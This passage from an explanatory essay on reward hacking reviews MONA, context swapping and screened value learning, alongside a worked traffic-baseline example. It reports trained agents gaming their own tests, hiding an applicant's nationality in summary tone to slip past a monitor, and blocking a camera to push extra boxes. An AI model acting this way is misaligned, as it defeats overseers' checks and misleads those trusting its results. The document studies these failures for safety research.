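An agent that cares only about the current week has no reason to invest in next week's baseline, but it also has no reason to make useful long-term plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to separate the two. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to maximise

r(immediate) + r(approval)

for the present step only. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. It must not depend on what actually happens later. The agent can therefore learn long-term plans that an overseer predicts will work, but training won't reward it for plans that succeed by undermining a later evaluation.

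The experiments compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier actions.

In the setting closest to the lorry town, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them, so it helped set the standard for its own later score. The first reward measured whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. Over ten training runs, ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too easy, and code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA produced a lower measured reward, but the code did better on the good tests.

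In another setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, it described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality imposed almost no penalties under either ordinary training or MONA (less than 0.002 out of 1). MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect its decisions.

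The last setting was a grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw the box fall. With longer planning horizons, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both boxes into the hole, but it didn't learn to do this with a horizon of one step.

These experiments are small, and two of them have only two steps. The coding model was already good at the task, so the researchers told it to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which they believe affected its learning in subtle ways. Still, the results show that removing the reward for preparing a later evaluation can stop a language model from preparing it, even when no overseer can detect the preparation.

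In another loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each episode and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, and the hidden signal returned. In the town, an approver who checked the measured impact after the next few refits would likewise restore the reward for moving the baseline. To avoid this, the approver would have to judge the planned routes without seeing their later scores.

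Farquhar and colleagues also stress that MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, so the length of a step matters. Suppose 40 extra vehicles earn the agent 10 a week. If each step is a week, adding them earns 10 and incurs a penalty of 40, so the agent doesn't add them. If the engineers treat a year as one step but still refit the baseline weekly, the same change earns 520 and incurs a penalty of about 398, because the agent can move the baseline and benefit from it within one step.

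### Moving the agents around

Short horizons can fail if a company keeps choosing the agents with the best results, as Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training showed. They propose context swapping, which trains many learners in parallel and moves each one to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes a sacrifice to improve its environment, the next learner there gets the benefit.

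In the simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to about the level seen without population-based training, except in small populations with frequent copying. With ten learners and copying after every step, the learners still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues found context swapping ineffective in the recommender simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated that comparison in 2022, it slowed learning at first, so users' preferences drifted less. It later made the recommenders more accurate, and because accurate recommendations kept showing users the same topics, their preferences ended up drifting further.

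This approach could also fail in another way. In the town example, suppose the company rotates its agents between many towns every week and compares their scores in week 26. If only one agent adds 40 vehicles wherever it goes, it keeps arriving in towns with a baseline of 100. It earns 5, is penalised 40 and scores −35, so the company doesn't copy it. But if all the agents have been adding 40 vehicles since week 1, the baseline is about 137 everywhere. An agent that adds 40 vehicles then scores 2.1, and one that adds none scores about −37. Rotation removes the benefit of being the first to raise a baseline, but once the baselines have risen, any agent that tries to bring traffic back down is penalised.

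### Screening what the agent learns from

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging changes by current values into a training method. Each time a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It then scores both copies' behaviour with a frozen estimate of future reward, based on what the agent has learned so far. The experience enters the training data only if including it doesn't lower the score.

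The method was tested in four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, each with a way to earn false reward. In one game, a switch made worthless rocks appear to be worth 10 points. In a robot-arm task, a hidden button gave 50 points. Over ten runs per task, the screened agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while the unscreened ones learned to exploit the false reward. Screening made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

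The method needs some initial experience free of cheating. In one grid game, screening had no benefit without it, but 300 steps of clean training were enough for every run to succeed. In a game where a bucket made dry tomatoes look watered, the method also needed a model of the world that the bucket couldn't fool. Much of the protection may come from the clean start, since freezing the reward model learned from it worked as well in five of the seven tasks. In another task, however, dropping the screening led to cheating and a sharp fall in true performance. Opryshko and colleagues concede that the method will accept harmful experience if the estimate already assigns high value to the wrong thing.

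This screening protects the agent's learned values from its own new experience, but it doesn't protect the data that engineers use to refit a baseline, because refitting is a separate learning process. The engineers could try applying the same rule to refits. Before accepting a new traffic count, they would predict how the agent would behave under the resulting baseline and check that this behaviour scored no worse against the old baseline. But if the agent already scores as well as it can against the old baseline, changing its behaviour can't raise that score and will usually lower it. The rule would therefore reject almost any refit that changed the agent's behaviour, including one that correctly added the school traffic.

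### Influence without an incentive

Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raise the main objection to these designs. They argue that an agent with no incentive to control a variable may still influence it systematically if the variable is correlated with something the agent does pursue. The agent may even behave as though it were manipulating the variable.

Suppose the engineers want to score the agent as though the baseline had stayed at 100, and they train a model on past weeks to predict the penalty. In weeks with few regular shortcut drivers, the baseline was near 100 and the penalty was high. In weeks with many, the baseline had risen and the penalty was low. The records contain no week with many shortcut drivers and a baseline of 100, so the model could attribute the low penalties to either variable. If it attributes them to the drivers, setting the baseline to 100 doesn't change the predicted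 penalty. The agent still scores better by getting more people to use the shortcut, which raises the real baseline as much as if the agent were trying to raise it.

Engineers can avoid this version of the problem by calculating the penalty from its formula instead of learning it, but that doesn't stop plain absorption.

Researchers who use the causal approach don't dispute this. Farquhar and colleagues write in the 2022 paper that an agent trained on a path-specific objective may still systematically affect the delicate variable as a side effect. The incentive test covers only what the agent would use to raise its score, so it can't guarantee that a variable is safe. They argue that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the variable is also "stable", meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to damage it. A reward function's code may well be stable, since an agent is unlikely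 to rewrite it by accident. They think stability is hard to prove in general, though a single counterexample can disprove it.

The agent's ordinary deliveries are enough to move a refitted baseline. These objective designs may therefore stop the agent from deliberately shaping the data, but the baseline will still absorb the agent's effects for as long as engineers refit it to traffic the agent has affected.

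How much these designs help depends on what the agent would do under the current baseline. When 40 extra vehicles earn only 5 a week and incur a penalty of 40, an agent that ignores future refits never adds them, so the baseline has no extra vehicles to absorb. When the first few vehicles are worth more than their penalty, as in the two-week example, removing the incentive only lowers the number added in week 1 from 24 to 20, and the next refit absorbs those 20 into the baseline.
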